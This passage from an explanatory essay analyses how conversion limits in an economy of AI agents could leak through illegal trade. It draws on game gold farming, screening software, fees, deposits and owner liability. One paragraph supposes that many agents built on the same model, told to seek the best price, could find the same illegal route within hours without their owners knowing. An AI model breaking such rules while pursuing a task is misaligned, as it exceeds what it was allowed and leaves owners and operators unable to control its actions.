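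Automatic checks help less the more often they flag honest transactions. Suppose 1,000 of a million daily transactions are illegal and software chooses which 1,000 to review. The table uses the same running cost and fine as before and again leaves out the fixed cost.

| Screening software | Transactions flagged | Illegal ones that reviewers find | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reviewers choose at random | – | 1 | 1.2% |
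| Flags 90% of illegal and 1% of honest transactions | 10,890 | 83 | 19% |
| Flags 90% of illegal and 0.1% of honest transactions | 1,899 | 474 | 182% |
| Flags 10% of illegal and 1% of honest transactions | 10,090 | 10 | 3.0% |

Even mediocre software would more than make up for the growth from 20,000 transactions a day to a million. The break-even gap would be 19%, compared with 11.6% before the growth. But if smugglers learned to avoid most of the flags, as in the last row, the gap would drop to 3%.

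An operator could skip the reviewers and punish everyone the software flags. In the second row, that would mean punishing people for almost 10,000 honest transactions a day. Jagex says that fewer than 1% of its bans are mistakes, which still allows for up to about 43,000 wrongful bans in Old School RuneScape in 2025. Wrongful bans could do more harm in an agent economy than in a game, because a business could fail if its agents suddenly couldn't pay their suppliers.

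### Why it might leak more

Software can also make smuggling cheaper. If someone can copy a working channel for $100 instead of $10,000, a channel carrying $100,000 breaks even at a gap of 11.7% instead of 22.1%. A hundredfold increase in volume would have the same effect, but here volume doesn't need to grow. Running costs could fall too, since an agent can split a transfer into thousands of small payments without tiring.

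Penalties may become less effective at the same time, because an owner who uses disposable accounts may never pay a fine. At a detection probability of 5% and without fixed costs, removing the fine lowers the break-even gap from 11.6% to 6.3%. Game operators have already faced this problem. Jagex's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* reports that most gold farming took place on free accounts, which farmers could create and throw away.

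Leakage might also start more suddenly than it does among human smugglers, who need time to recruit couriers and find buyers. That delay gives the authorities a chance to respond while the trade is small. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that automated payment decisions could be highly correlated. If thousands of agents run on the same model and their owners tell them to find the best price, many could discover the same illegal route within hours, and some owners might not know that their agents were breaking a rule.

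The comparison with games has limits. People play for fun, and many buyers care about an account for reasons unrelated to money. An agent's owner is more likely to compare the gain with the expected penalty, so the break-even condition should fit agent economies better than games. But a game's operator controls the entire world in which its currency has value. If agents used one currency across many companies' services, no single company could close a route as Jagex did.

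### Narrowing the gap

Removing the reward for leakage is the most dependable remedy because it works without inspections. An operator could raise the conversion limit automatically as agents' earnings grow. In the earlier example, the price would have returned to $1 if the operator had redeemed 6 million credits a month instead of 1 million, because the other 4 million could still have sold at that price outside.

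Letting owners convert credits more freely weakens insulation, because a crash among agents can reach everyone else faster. Narrowing the gap also lets richer users buy more, which is a problem if the limit exists to keep purchasing power equal between users. An operator therefore has to decide how much insulation it needs before deciding how much leakage to accept.

Leakage also weakens insulation, so a strict limit may insulate an agent economy less than the rules suggest. Skuhrovec (2009), in *Inflation of Virtual Currencies*, found that the exchange rate between the euro and the Chinese yuan was one cause of long-run inflation in World of Warcraft. The game had no official link to either currency, but the exchange rate affected its prices through the illegal trade in gold. An operator whose limit leaks would face similar outside shocks and would have no records of the trade that transmitted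 them.

### Charging for conversion

The operator could charge a fee for conversion above the limit instead of forbidding it. Most owners would use the legal exchange as long as the fee was lower than the cost of the illegal route, and the operator would learn how much money was crossing the boundary.

A high fee can't substitute for enforcement, because the quality of inspection determines how high the fee can be. If the illegal route costs 11.7%, a fee of 10% would keep most conversion legal. If inspection weakens until the illegal route costs 1.2%, the fee has to be below that, too small to slow anyone down much.

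The exchange would also have to work in both directions, unlike Bonds and Tokens. Even then, the operator should expect more total conversion, as in Sony's game. This is a poor result if the barrier exists to contain crashes, though legal conversion is at least easy to see and slow down.

A fixed fee would fail in a panic, because owners who expect their credits to lose half their value by tomorrow would pay 10% to convert them today. The operator could suspend conversion, but that would create the largest price gap just when the most people want to get out. Experience with dual exchange rates suggests that a suspension can give the operator time but leaks more the longer it lasts.

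### Making checks grow with value

With a million transactions a day, reviewers would have to check 50,000 of them to keep the detection probability at 5%. At $2 per check, that would cost $100,000 a day. If each transaction is a 10-cent payment, the day's payments also total $100,000, so checking would cost as much as the payments are worth.

The operator would spend less if it chose transactions in proportion to their value, so that every dollar has the same chance of inspection. Splitting a transfer into small payments would then not reduce the risk of inspection. But a reviewer who finds one illegal 10-cent payment must be able to trace the rest of the transfer, or the smuggler loses only 10 cents. This requires linking payments to their owners, who would lose some privacy. As in customs, the operator would also need to check a small random sample of the accounts that its software rates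 as safe.

Another option is to check conversions at the exchange, where credits become ordinary money. Denton argues that enforcement at such points need not be perfect, as long as it makes bad behaviour inconvenient. The checks could cover each owner's total conversions, which are far fewer than the payments between agents. They would miss private deals in which one owner buys another's credits with dollars, as gold buyers do.

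### Making owners pay

Because nobody can fine an agent, the operator has to decide in advance who is liable. Denton mentions three candidates: the person who deployed the agent, the company that developed it and the platform that hosts it. The deployer usually gains from the leak and is the natural choice, but may be hard to find. A platform is easier to find and can monitor its users, but if it has to pay for their violations, it will probably turn away customers whose agents look even slightly risky.

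Authorities outside the agent economy can help with owners who are registered businesses, because a registered company that owes tax cannot disappear as easily as a seller with only a free game account. The European Union's top court ruled in one company's case that sales of game gold are not exempt from value-added tax, according to Lithuania's Tax Disputes Commission in *The ECJ has ruled that the sale of gold coins*.

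Owners could also pay a deposit before their agents start trading, which the operator would keep if it caught them breaking the rules. With a 5% chance of detection, a deposit of $1,650 would make exploiting a 15% gap unprofitable for an owner who could move $1,000 before any check. With a 0.1% chance, the deposit would have to be $139,000. That would exclude almost everyone, and even $1,650 would exclude many of the people equal allotments are supposed to help.

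Limits on new accounts burden poorer owners less. Jagex allowed new free accounts to give away no more than 25,000 gold a day, worth about 11 cents at the price Heeks recorded in 2009. An agent economy could likewise start each owner with a low conversion limit and raise it as the owner builds a record. Honest newcomers would have to wait, and smugglers would have a reason to buy or steal established accounts. Employees who can raise limits could also sell increases, so someone outside their department should regularly check the limits they have granted against the published rules.
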